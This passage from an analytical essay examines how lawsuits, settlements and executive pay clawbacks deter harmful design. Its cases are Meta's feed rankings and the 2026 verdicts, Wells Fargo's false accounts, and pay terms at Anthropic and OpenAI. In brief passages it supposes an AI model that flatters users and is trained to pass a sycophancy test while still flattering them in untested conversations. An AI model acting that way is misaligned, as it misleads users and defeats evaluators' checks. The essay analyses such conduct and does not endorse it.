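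Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction and eventually set it to zero, about four years after introducing the emojis. It made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. The reduction limited the spread of the bad content, but Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* attributes the final cut to evidence that users disliked seeing angry reactions. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the company also cut its live video multiplier from as much as 600 to 60 after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Neither account mentions a fear of lawsuits. Users' displeasure is enough to explain the main correction, as it is for OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic update.

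### The Los Angeles verdict

The first trial over addictive design concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian (KGM in court papers). She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in 2023, and TikTok and Snap settled before trial. She claimed negligence and failure to warn, alleging that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had led to addiction, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters, and she described the "rush" she got from likes and notifications.

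Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, testified. Kaley's lawyer argued that the companies knew their products harmed children and put profit first. On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of the jury found that the companies had been negligent and had known of the risk to minors without adequately warning users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* gives the award as $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for the rest.

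Meta mainly argued that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to one app. The jury needed to find only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's injuries, and the families suing OpenAI face the same test for causation. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube followed within a week.

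### New Mexico and the other states

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought his case in two phases. In the first, the state accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers its apps posed to young users, including sexual exploitation. On March 24, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375m.

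A judge heard the second phase without a jury. It concerned public nuisance, a doctrine traditionally used by states against conduct such as polluting a river. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right comparable to clean air or water, and that teenagers also use other companies' platforms. Judge Bryan Biedscheid rejected this defence in August. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that he compared the harm to factory pollution because it spreads from the apps to families, schools, hospitals and the police. He ordered Meta to pay $567m, including $420m for treatment. Meta must also follow a list of safety measures for five years and report on its progress twice a year. The measures include a limit of 90 hours a month for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional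 $567 million*. Meta said it would appeal against both decisions.

A larger group of states went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, on August 18. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive, hidden the risks and illegally collected data about children under 13. Meta denied this. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted. The states also questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts users to close Instagram. He had promoted it in public, but an internal document showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

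Meta settled the day after Mosseri's testimony. It agreed to a two-hour daily limit for under-18s that only a parent can lift, a block on overnight use, the option of a feed without personalised ranking, and an independent auditor who can report to the attorneys general. *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) puts the guaranteed payment at $12.1bn. The total could reach about $17bn, or $18bn by Meta's count, which includes a separate agreement with Texas. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, the amount above the guaranteed payment depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making payments too.

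The auditor and the time limits make this settlement resemble regulation. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, said in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) that some of the changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation. The conditional payment also addresses a weakness of suing one company at a time, which is that a platform may lose teenagers to a rival if it is the only one to restrict their use.

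### Whether the law protects a feed's design

Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for other people's posts, is the main legal obstacle to these claims. The argument for applying it to feed design is that any injury must come from the posts, since an endless feed of blank pages would addict nobody, and that choosing and arranging other people's posts is what a publisher does. Companies can similarly argue that selecting and ordering posts is editorial judgment protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated feeds that platforms curate under their own content rules as protected expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave.

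The plaintiffs reply that they object to the design, not the content. Autoplay and infinite scrolling remove natural stopping points whatever the next video shows. This argument is weaker for ranking weights. Giving five points to an angry reaction did harm by promoting certain kinds of post, so a complaint about it soon becomes a complaint about those posts. Ranking weights, the feature most like a reward signal, are therefore the hardest to challenge on this theory.

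Judge Kuhl accepted the distinction between design and content when she upheld the Los Angeles verdict. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid held Meta liable for a nuisance that its algorithms contributed to, but repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment when he refused to order changes to the algorithm, infinite scrolling or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). One court let a jury award damages over features that another thought it could not order Meta to change. The different remedies may partly explain this, because an order on how to arrange posts restricts a publisher more directly than damages for past injuries do. The appeals could still remove the distinction between design and content, in Meta's favor or against it.

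Claims about a company's own statements mostly avoid the problem, and they have produced much larger awards than Kaley's. The first New Mexico jury punished Meta for misleading the public. Another jury did the same in the state's separate suit over Facebook's handling of personal data and its content policies, which led to a $25bn penalty in October. Such liability is an incomplete deterrent to harmful design, because a company can avoid it by describing an addictive feature honestly or by saying less about safety.

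### Eight years and a fraction of revenue

Facebook deployed its ranking formula in early 2018, and the first verdicts over Meta's platforms came just over eight years later. Kaley's case was in litigation for only about three of those years. Facebook had stopped rewarding angry reactions well before any jury trial began.

A delay that long weakens deterrence even if the company eventually pays in full. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $60m due in eight years is worth about $28m today. In the earlier invented example, that would make the liability smaller than the $50m gain, and so too small to deter, unless the court added interest. AI developers also replace their products faster. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT, so after eight years a court might be judging a model several generations old.

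The table compares Meta's payments with its 2025 revenue, which was $200.97bn according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026).

| Case | Basis | Meta's payment | Share of 2025 revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March 2026 | Negligence and failure to warn | $4.2m | 0.002% | On appeal |
| New Mexico, March 2026 | Misleading consumers | $375m | 0.19% | Meta plans to appeal |
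| New Mexico, August 2026 | Public nuisance | $567m | 0.28% | Meta plans to appeal |
| Federal court, August 2026 | Consumer protection and children's privacy | At least $12.1bn over ten years | 6.0%, or 0.6% a year | Settled |
| New Mexico, October 2026 | Misleading consumers, mainly about privacy | $25bn | 12.4% | Meta plans to appeal |

Meta earns its share of Kaley's award in about 11 minutes. YouTube, with annual revenue of just over $60bn, earns its $1.8m share in about 16 minutes.

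### Small awards and thousands of pending cases

Critics have good reason to call these sums small. The two New Mexico awards over child safety total $942m, less than two days of Meta's revenue, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Engstrom called the states' settlement "hardly a body blow", and Florida's attorney general, who refused to join it, called the payouts "peanuts". In the privacy case, New Mexico's lawyers asked for at least $35bn, arguing that only a sum large enough to move the share price would change Meta's behaviour. The Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026) reports that the judge awarded $25bn and that the shares were trading 2% higher soon afterwards.

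The expected cost as a share of total revenue is a poor measure of deterrence, though, because the gain from a particular design choice may be far smaller than total revenue. If autoplay for teenagers brought Meta $500m a year, an expected cost of $1.2bn a year would be a reason to drop it, however rich the company was. Meta has not published how much it gains from autoplay for teenagers, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

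The privacy penalty also shows how a state can penalize harm that is spread thinly across many people. New Mexico law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and jurors counted more than 43 million violations based on how many people each misleading statement reached. The state did not have to find millions of victims and measure each one's loss. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that the judge thought state law warranted more than $219bn but reduced the penalty. Unlike damages for one injured user, a penalty counted this way can grow with the size of the audience, but the appeal will test how large a penalty the Constitution permits.

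Pending cases may make addictive design much more costly. In *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, Morris cites Bloomberg's count of about 9,800 personal injury cases against the four largest social media companies, including some 2,000 by school districts. If Meta paid an average of $3.5m in each of the other 7,800, the total would be about $27bn, or 14% of a year's revenue. That is probably too high, because Meta is not necessarily a defendant in every case and lawyers tend to bring strong cases to trial first. Meta's shares fell by more than 7% the day after the Los Angeles verdict. The company was worth over $1 trillion, so it lost more than $70bn in value, far more than the two March awards combined. Investors may have been pricing in future cases, although other news could have contributed.

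The case for forced disclosure is more mixed. The states relied heavily on internal research obtained through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. But a company can avoid further exposure by settling. Meta settled with the states before Zuckerberg had to testify, and in October it settled the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection. Head Topics' *Snap settles social media addiction trial days after Meta* notes that such settlements keep executives off the stand and internal documents out of public view. The ranking weights became public through a leak years before these trials.

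The volume of litigation has forced Meta to change its products, and it probably matters more than any single award. Evidence of deterrence would require companies that have not settled with the states, such as TikTok and YouTube, to drop a profitable feature because of what happened to Meta.

### Ranking weights and reward signals compared

A ranking formula and a reward signal both turn users' responses into a score, and that score can rise when the user is worse off. Facebook counted an angry reaction as a sign of meaningful interaction, much as OpenAI counted a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. In both cases, some employees recognised the risk before the company corrected it.

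Facebook's weights sorted posts that other people had written, so engineers could set the angry reaction's weight to zero and the ranking would change at once. A reward signal changes the model itself, and removing the signal later does not undo what the model has learned, so the developer has to retrain it or restore an older version. A court also could not easily copy the states' demand for a feed without personalised ranking, because a chatbot without any reward training would be a poor assistant.

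Kaley had to connect her illness to years of scrolling through several companies' apps. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots can make that connection more easily if they have chat records, and Section 230 is less likely to block their claims. In the New Mexico case, Judge Biedscheid left Meta's feed algorithm unchanged but ordered the company to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with children in the state. Meta might be able to comply by filtering the chatbots' replies, without changing what it rewards in training.

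## Wells Fargo's sales targets and the recovery of executive pay

Damages against Meta come out of the company's funds, and the managers who chose its ranking weights keep their bonuses. A clawback takes back the managers' pay instead. The best-known American example followed a scandal at Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks. Managers there judged branch staff on how many products they sold, so staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

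### How sales targets produced false accounts

Wells Fargo's strategy was cross-selling, which meant getting each customer to hold several of its products. Its branch division, the Community Bank, set sales targets that rose almost every year and passed them down to regions, branches and individual bankers. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, gives the bonus scale for early 2012. A banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, rising to $500 for eleven a day and $800 for thirteen. Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

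The bonuses were small, and the investigators concluded that they were not the main cause of the misconduct. The law firm reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had resigned or lost their jobs over sales misconduct. Those employees often blamed pressure to meet targets but seldom mentioned bonuses. They had some motive to blame their managers, but other evidence supports their account. Managers ranked staff against each other, promoted the best sellers, and sometimes moved or dismissed people who fell short. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed a gauntlet, and each manager ran down it to a whiteboard to report the latest sales. Changing only the bonus scale would have left most of that pressure in place.

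Wells Fargo tried to measure the quality of sales as well as their number. It tracked the share of new accounts that customers funded, and from 2010 district managers could lose some of their bonus if that share fell below 85%. Some employees responded by moving a customer's money from an existing account into an unauthorised one, or by depositing and then withdrawing their own. Others entered false telephone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might complain. One branch manager's instructions led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. AI developers who add a new score to correct a flawed one face the same risk that the new score will be gamed too.

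Each year's target started from the previous year's sales, so when staff opened unwanted accounts one year, they had to open even more the next. The accounting firm PwC later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorised.

### What managers and directors knew

By August 2004, Wells Fargo's own investigators had concluded in a memorandum that employees were manipulating sales figures because they feared losing their jobs. The investigators counted 63 cases in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales targets, as two other banks had done with good results. The chief auditor received the memorandum, but the bank's directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up.

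In 2004 Carrie Tolstedt, who then ran regional banking, wrote to John Stumpf, the future chief executive, that a bank paying its staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". She nevertheless kept the sales model when she took charge of the whole Community Bank in 2007. In 2012, managers on the West Coast asked her division to stop rewarding sales of second current accounts to existing customers. Her senior team treated such requests as haggling over targets.

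Stumpf learned in late 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for sales misconduct. He took this as good news because it suggested that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the figure included only the employees the bank had caught, and the bank dismissed another 1% every year.

The Los Angeles Times exposed the practices late in 2013, and managers first listed them for the board as a significant risk in February 2014. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney had sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed. Managers reported 230 dismissals from a single investigation. Internal investigators had counted 1,229 departures over sales misconduct in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft of the presentation had included the 1% figure, but staff deleted it during a conference call, and none of the participants the law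 firm interviewed could remember why. The directors say they learned of the full total, about 5,300 dismissals over five years, only when the bank settled with regulators and the city attorney in September 2016.

This account of what the directors did not know comes from the directors. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee were harsher, writing that the bank had failed to adopt even the most common industry practices in risk management. The directors also say they had serious doubts about Tolstedt by October 2015. In February 2016 several members of the pay committee challenged Stumpf's request to treat her like her colleagues, but the committee agreed to it. Wells Fargo's *2017 Proxy Statement* (2017) shows that she received a share award of $7.5m, the same as three other senior executives, and a small rise in salary.

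Since 2013, the terms of executives' performance shares had allowed the committee to cancel awards for conduct that might have seriously harmed the bank's reputation. When the 2013 awards came due in March 2016, the committee decided that those terms did not apply and paid Stumpf one and a half times the target number of shares.

### Pay cancelled and pay returned

The board acted in late September 2016, after the bank had agreed to pay $185m in fines and senators had berated Stumpf at a public hearing. Stumpf forfeited $41m in share awards. He had not received any of this money, as Fortune (2016) pointed out, although newspapers called the forfeiture a clawback. In April 2017 the board made its one large recovery of money already paid, deciding to take back about $28m that Stumpf had received from the 2013 award.

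| Pay affected | Amount | Had the executive received it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stumpf's unvested share awards | $41m | No |
| Stumpf's 2013 share award | $28m | Yes, in March 2016 |
| Tolstedt's unvested share awards | $19m | No |
| Tolstedt's vested share options | $47m | She held the options but had not used them |
| Bonuses and share awards of eight other executives | $32m | No |

Wells Fargo (2017) put the total at more than $180m. The items in the table come to $167m, of which executives had already received only about a sixth. Tolstedt returned nothing that the bank had paid her. The $47m was the profit she could have made by using her options to buy shares at a fixed price. She still held the options in April 2017 because the board had threatened to dismiss her for cause at once unless she agreed not to use them until the investigation ended. Without that agreement, she could have bought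 and sold the shares, and the bank would have had to pursue her for the proceeds.

Stumpf's reported pay for 2014 to 2016 came to $62m and Tolstedt's to $27m. Those totals include awards that they later forfeited, so the sums actually paid are a better comparison. According to the Star Tribune's *CEO Pay Watch Wells Fargo & Co*, Stumpf realised $66m in 2013 alone, most of it from shares granted about three years earlier. That $66m is more than twice what the bank ever took back. Allegations of sales misconduct peaked in the last quarter of 2013.

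After the clawback and forfeitures, Stumpf still had stock worth more than $80m and a pension of $22.7m, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). He had also collected more than $60m in salary and bonuses over his career. These sums total about $163m, so the $28m he returned was roughly 15% of what he had received, ignoring tax and changes in the share price. Tolstedt still owned about 960,000 shares in February 2017, worth about $44m at the share price when Stumpf resigned.

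Comparing a sanction with an executive's total wealth is a poor way to judge deterrence, as comparing it with total revenue was for Meta. Nobody has established how much of the two executives' pay came from the false accounts. If the accounts added only a few million dollars to Stumpf's awards, losing $69m was a heavy sanction. But before September 2016 he had little reason to expect that loss, because the pay committee had repeatedly chosen not to act.

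### Regulators, prosecutors and the directors' insurers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also sought penalties against individuals. In January 2020 Stumpf accepted a $17.5m fine and a lifetime ban from banking. The OCC also brought charges against five other former executives. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Issues Notice of Charges* lists the penalties the OCC first sought. Tolstedt settled in 2023, agreeing to pay $17m and accept a ban. Three others contested the charges for more than five years.

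| Former executive | Sought in 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer of the Community Bank | $5m | $10m | Nothing |
| David Julian and Paul McLinko, senior auditors | $2.5m together | $8.5m together | $150,000 together |

Michael Hsu, the acting head of the OCC under President Biden, imposed the January 2025 penalties days before the administration changed. All three executives appealed. In April, the OCC (2025) settled with the two auditors for less than 2% of what Hsu had ordered them to pay. In November, a consent order replaced Russ Anderson's penalty and ban, according to regreport.info's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order* (2025). American Banker reported the end of the effort in *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. An executive at another bank could reasonably conclude that a penalty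 is worth contesting.

Tolstedt was the only senior executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination by withholding information about the scale of the misconduct from the OCC. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge imposed three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine. Her conviction was for concealing the misconduct, not for setting sales targets that staff could meet only by cheating. The largest awards against Meta were likewise for its statements rather than its design. The Securities and Exchange Commission also penalised Tolstedt and Stumpf over misleading statements to investors. The bank paid $3bn in 2020 to settle federal criminal and civil investigations, at its shareholders' expense.

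Shareholders brought a derivative suit against the directors and senior executives on the company's behalf. In 2020 a federal judge in California approved a settlement under which the defendants' insurers paid the bank $240m, and the directors did not have to contribute. The parties valued related pay cuts and governance changes at another $80m. A payment by insurers can compensate a company and may raise the price of insurance, but it gives an individual director little financial reason to ask harder questions.

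Shareholders could also have voted the directors out, but they re-elected all 15 in April 2017 and approved the executives' pay at the same meeting. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on votes, had recommended opposing 12 of the directors. In Wells Fargo's *All 15 Directors Receive Majority of Votes Cast*, the chairman acknowledged "a clear message of dissatisfaction".

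### Whether clawbacks change behaviour

The main improvements at Wells Fargo came before any senior executive lost pay over the scandal. Quarterly allegations of sales misconduct fell from 1,469 at the end of 2013 to 958 in early 2016. The share of new accounts that received a deposit rose from below 80% in 2012 to above 95% in 2016. The bank paused some of its monitoring in late 2013 and early 2014, which may have reduced the number of recorded cases, but both measures improved. Press coverage, closer supervision and slightly lower targets are more likely causes than fear of clawback. The bank announced that it would end sales targets on September 13, 2016, five days after its settlements and 12 days before the board acted on pay.

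The forfeiture might still have deterred executives elsewhere. A Reuters article published by Fortune, *Wells Fargo* (2016), reported that it had "sent a chill through Wall Street". This is evidence that bankers noticed the forfeiture, but not that they changed any sales targets.

Most statistical research concerns a narrower kind of clawback, which companies adopted to recover pay based on false accounts. DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, compared American companies that adopted one with similar companies that did not, before and after adoption. The adopters' financial reporting improved relative to the others'. For instance, they became less likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Investors also responded more strongly to the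 adopters' earnings announcements, which suggests investors trusted the numbers more.

Comparing adopters with similar companies that did not adopt is better than looking only at adopters, but the companies still chose whether to adopt a clawback. A board that introduces one may also be hiring better auditors or replacing a careless finance chief, and matching companies on size and past performance cannot fully rule that out.

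*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2015) examines whether managers changed how they manipulated profit after their firms adopted clawbacks. A manager can raise reported profit through accounting estimates, such as assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or by changing the business itself, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Only the first method is likely to lead to a correction of the accounts, and so to a clawback. After firms adopted clawbacks, managers used the first method less and the second more, and the total amount of manipulation did not fall. Profits improved at first, but the gain later reversed.

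Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shift, because a penalty on one activity makes the alternatives more attractive. A clawback at an AI developer could go wrong in the same way. If executives lost pay only when a model failed a published test for sycophancy, they would have reason to train it to pass that test, and it might still flatter users in conversations the test did not cover.

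The American rule that makes listed companies recover pay after accounting restatements would not have applied to Stumpf's $28m, because the scandal led to no restatement. The false accounts harmed customers but hardly affected the bank's financial results. Even the cross-selling figure reported to investors would have fallen by at most 0.02 products per customer, for example from 6.16 to 6.14, if the bank had excluded every account without a deposit. The board could recover the pay only because its own clawback terms covered more than restatements.

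In a laboratory, researchers can assign pay rules, which avoids the problem that companies choose their own. *How Do Bonus Cap and Clawback Affect Risk and Effort Choice?* (Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka, 2018) reports an experiment of this kind for the Bank of England, in which participants chose between investments under different bonus schemes. They took less risk when the scheme capped their bonus or cancelled it after poor results than when the bonus simply rose with returns. But the difference shrank or disappeared when participants had to reach a high target before earning any bonus. Wells Fargo's bankers worked under that kind of scheme, since they had to pass minimum sales thresholds to qualify. An experiment with modest stakes cannot show how a chief executive with $100m in shares would behave, but it suggests that a clawback works poorly alongside a demanding target.

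### Deferred bonuses at British banks

British regulators have gone further than American ones in making the recovery of bankers' pay compulsory. After the 2008 financial crisis, they required banks to defer a large part of the bonuses of senior staff and others who could expose the bank to serious risk, with a minimum of 60% for the highest earners. A bank must be able to cancel deferred pay if it finds misconduct or a serious failure of risk management, a step British rules call malus. For bonuses awarded since 2015, it must also be able to claw back money already paid, generally for seven years after the award, or up to ten years for senior managers if an investigation is still open.

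These triggers do not depend on an error in the accounts, so they could apply to conduct like Wells Fargo's. A similar rule with a seven-year period, applied in April 2017, would have covered any bonus awarded to Stumpf since April 2010, whereas the board recovered money from only one award.

British banks also find it easier to cancel pay than to recover it. They can cancel an award by not delivering it, but to recover money they may have to sue a former employee who has already paid tax on it and spent some of the rest. In the best-known recent case, the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2023 that Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, had recklessly approved a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays then announced that he would lose bonuses and share awards worth £17.8m, which he had not yet received. Public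 examples of British banks recovering large bonuses already paid to executives are rare.

Regulators have since loosened the rules. In 2023 they abolished a rule limiting bonuses to twice a banker's salary, arguing that the cap had pushed up fixed pay, which a bank cannot easily cut or recover. In October 2025 they reduced the time that the most senior bankers must wait for their full bonus from up to eight years to four, and let them receive the first part after one year instead of three.

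Abolishing the cap strengthens deterrence by letting banks put more pay at risk, but shorter deferral weakens it by giving them less time to cancel that pay. Suppose a senior banker has £600,000 in deferred bonus. Under the earlier rules, the bank could pay it in five equal parts from year three to year seven, leaving £480,000 unpaid after the year-three payment. With four equal payments from year one to year four, only £150,000 would be left after year three. Wells Fargo's investigators wrote their warning 12 years before the board acted, so even the longer deferral would have ended too soon for the board to cancel the early bonuses. The latest change is too recent to show whether bankers behave differently under it.

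### Reluctant boards, higher salaries and cautious managers

The most common objection to clawbacks is that boards rarely use them, and Wells Fargo's record largely supports it. The heads of risk and human resources advised the pay committee that sales misconduct did not require pay cuts for 2013 or 2014. In February 2016 they recommended cutting the incentive pay of managers below the top level by 1% to 3%. The forfeitures came only after the Senate hearing, and Fortune doubted that the board would have acted without it. Directors have reasons to hesitate, since they approved the pay and taking it back draws attention to their own supervision. A compulsory rule enforced by a regulator, as in Britain, answers part of this objection.

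Critics also expect executives to demand higher pay in return for the risk of losing it. The pay of Wells Fargo's chief financial officer rose from $9.3m in 2016 to $11.9m in 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018), but this is weak evidence because the board had cancelled his 2016 bonus and the increase may reflect its return. Britain's bonus cap is more relevant, since banks responded to it by raising salaries. A clawback could prompt a similar shift. This would weaken the clawback, since the Los Angeles Times found no precedent for an American company trying to recover an executive's salary because of wrongdoing, but it would also weaken the incentive to chase the target.

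There is better evidence that clawbacks make managers cautious. Babenko and colleagues found in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* that American companies with stronger provisions followed more conservative investment and financial policies and became less risky. Shareholders may lose if managers turn down good projects. But when much of the harm would fall on customers or strangers, a company takes more risk than is good for society, so a deterrent should produce some caution.

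A greater danger is that executives facing a clawback will hide problems instead of fixing them. Tolstedt and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board even when they seemed unlikely to lose pay, and a more credible threat would have given them more to lose by reporting the dismissals. The board partly allowed for this in February 2017, when it dismissed four managers for cause, including the executive chiefly responsible for the sales targets, but gave credit to others who had challenged the targets in good faith.

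## Pay terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Wells Fargo's board could take back Stumpf's $28m only because the bank's recovery terms went further than the law required. A board at an AI developer would need similar terms, and its executives would need to hold pay worth recovering. The best evidence on both is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. An American company must file this form before it first sells shares to the public, and the form must disclose what its top executives earn.

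### What Anthropic's executives earn

The filing covers Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. NDTV Profit gives their pay for 2025.

| | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Krishna Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Share awards | $9.26m | $9.26m | None |
| Share options | $4.03m | $4.03m | None |
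| Other, mainly security and a share buyback | $4.01m | $2.46m | $14,000 (pension) |
| Total | $17.96m | $16.41m | $720,250 |

The items add up to each total, so none of the three received a cash bonus for revenue, user growth or anything else. The Amodeis' share awards vest in stages, giving them full rights to some of the shares each quarter. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the first twelfth was due to vest in February 2026, so equal quarterly stages would end in November 2028. The awards also carried what the company calls a performance condition, which required only that the SEC declare the registration statement effective. The SEC did so on November 18, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. With that condition met, whether the Amodeis receive the remaining shares depends mostly on whether they stay at the company.

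The reported totals greatly understate what the executives stand to gain. Dario Amodei's 2025 award is 1,717,000 shares, worth $142.5m at the offer price of $83. Rao received no new shares in 2025, but when he joined in 2024 he got options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each. At $83 a share, the profit on those options would be $1.14bn.

None of the awards reported from the filing depends on a safety measure. Owning shares gives executives only a weak reason to fear damages. If Anthropic had to pay the $400m in the earlier hypothetical example, it would lose about 0.04% of its $1.1 trillion value at the offer price. If its share price fell by the same proportion, Dario Amodei's 2025 award would lose about $52,000 in value. He would lose much more if a scandal drove customers away, but until then a profitable harmful change would make his shares more valuable.

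Anthropic also has revenue targets, though its executives' reported pay does not depend on them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30bn of funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue. The targets are blacked out in the published contract.

Severance agreements signed in October 2026 could make it harder to withhold executives' pay. The co-founders would each receive up to 24 months' salary, or $2.76m at their current rate, if they left in certain circumstances, and Rao would receive 12 months'. More importantly, their time-based share awards would vest faster, so a departing executive might collect shares that the board could otherwise cancel. Rao qualifies if the company dismisses him without cause or he leaves for good reason, according to Financial Express. Employment contracts usually limit "cause" to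 fraud, crime and serious misconduct, which would probably not include approving a reward signal that later proved harmful.

The 33 exhibits that Rijo lists include equity plans and severance terms but no separate policy for recovering pay. Anthropic may still have one, because companies file that policy with their annual report, and Anthropic's first is due in early 2027. Nasdaq requires every company it lists to have such a policy, though the minimum it requires is narrow.

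### What Rule 10D-1 covers

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to make listed companies recover pay awarded in error. The SEC adopted Rule 10D-1 in 2022, and Nasdaq's version took effect in October 2023. The rule covers nearly every listed company, including those, like Anthropic, whose founders hold most of the votes. It does not cover OpenAI, whose shares do not trade on an exchange. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

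The rule applies to current and former executive officers, including the president, the finance and accounting chiefs, the heads of major divisions and anyone else who makes policy for the company. It covers only pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure such as revenue, profit or the share price. It excludes salaries, purely discretionary bonuses, and shares that vest with time or on a non-financial event, such as the SEC's approval of a registration statement. It also exempts pay received before the company listed, so it could not apply to any of the pay in the table above.

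The rule applies only when a company restates its accounts to correct a significant error in figures it has already published. The company must then work out what each officer would have received on the corrected figures over the last three completed financial years before it had to restate, and recover the excess. It must do this even if the officer was not at fault, and it may not reimburse the officer or pay for insurance against the loss. A board can decline to recover the money only in a few cases, for instance when recovery would cost more than the amount owed. In these respects the rule is stricter than anything Wells Fargo's directors faced.

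### A harmful reward change under the rule

Suppose the head of products at a fictional publicly listed developer gives more weight to users' approval at the start of 2027. Subscribers stay longer, and revenue for the year reaches $44bn instead of the expected $40bn. Her pay consists of a $1m salary, $20m in shares that vest over time, and a bonus of $1m for every $1bn of revenue above $40bn. In early 2029 a lawsuit reveals that the model had been assuring seriously ill users that they did not need treatment, and the company pays $2bn to settle.

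The rule covers her $4m bonus because the company is listed, she is an executive officer, and the bonus depends on revenue. But subscribers did pay the $44bn, and the settlement is a cost for 2029, so the 2027 accounts remain correct. The company has nothing to restate and therefore recovers none of the bonus.

The last column of the table adds an unrelated mistake. Also in early 2029, accountants find that the company recorded $1bn of 2028 subscriptions in 2027.

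| Pay for 2027 | Amount | Recovered after the harm alone | Recovered if the company also restates revenue to $43bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1m | $0 | $0 |
| Revenue bonus | $4m | $0 | $1m |
| Shares that vest with time | $20m | $0 | $0 |

She returns $1m because of a bookkeeping error, and would have to even if the reward change had been harmless. If the accountants found the error in 2031, the company would look back only to 2028 and she would keep the whole bonus. The harm itself could conceivably lead to a restatement if managers had known in 2027 that the company would probably have to pay damages and had left the cost out of the accounts. Correcting that omission would reduce profit but not revenue, so it would not affect her bonus. The research manager who proposed the change is not an executive officer and keeps his bonus in all these cases.

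An older law, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers more kinds of pay. It lets the SEC recover a chief executive's and a chief financial officer's bonuses, share awards (including those that vest only with time) and profits from share sales. But it applies to a single 12-month period, and it too requires a restatement, which must have resulted from misconduct.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

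OpenAI once claimed a much broader power to cancel pay, and it used the threat to discourage criticism. It gave employees profit participation units, which were rights to a share of future profits. Employees could turn these units into cash only when the company arranged a sale. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it or to mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose units that had already vested.

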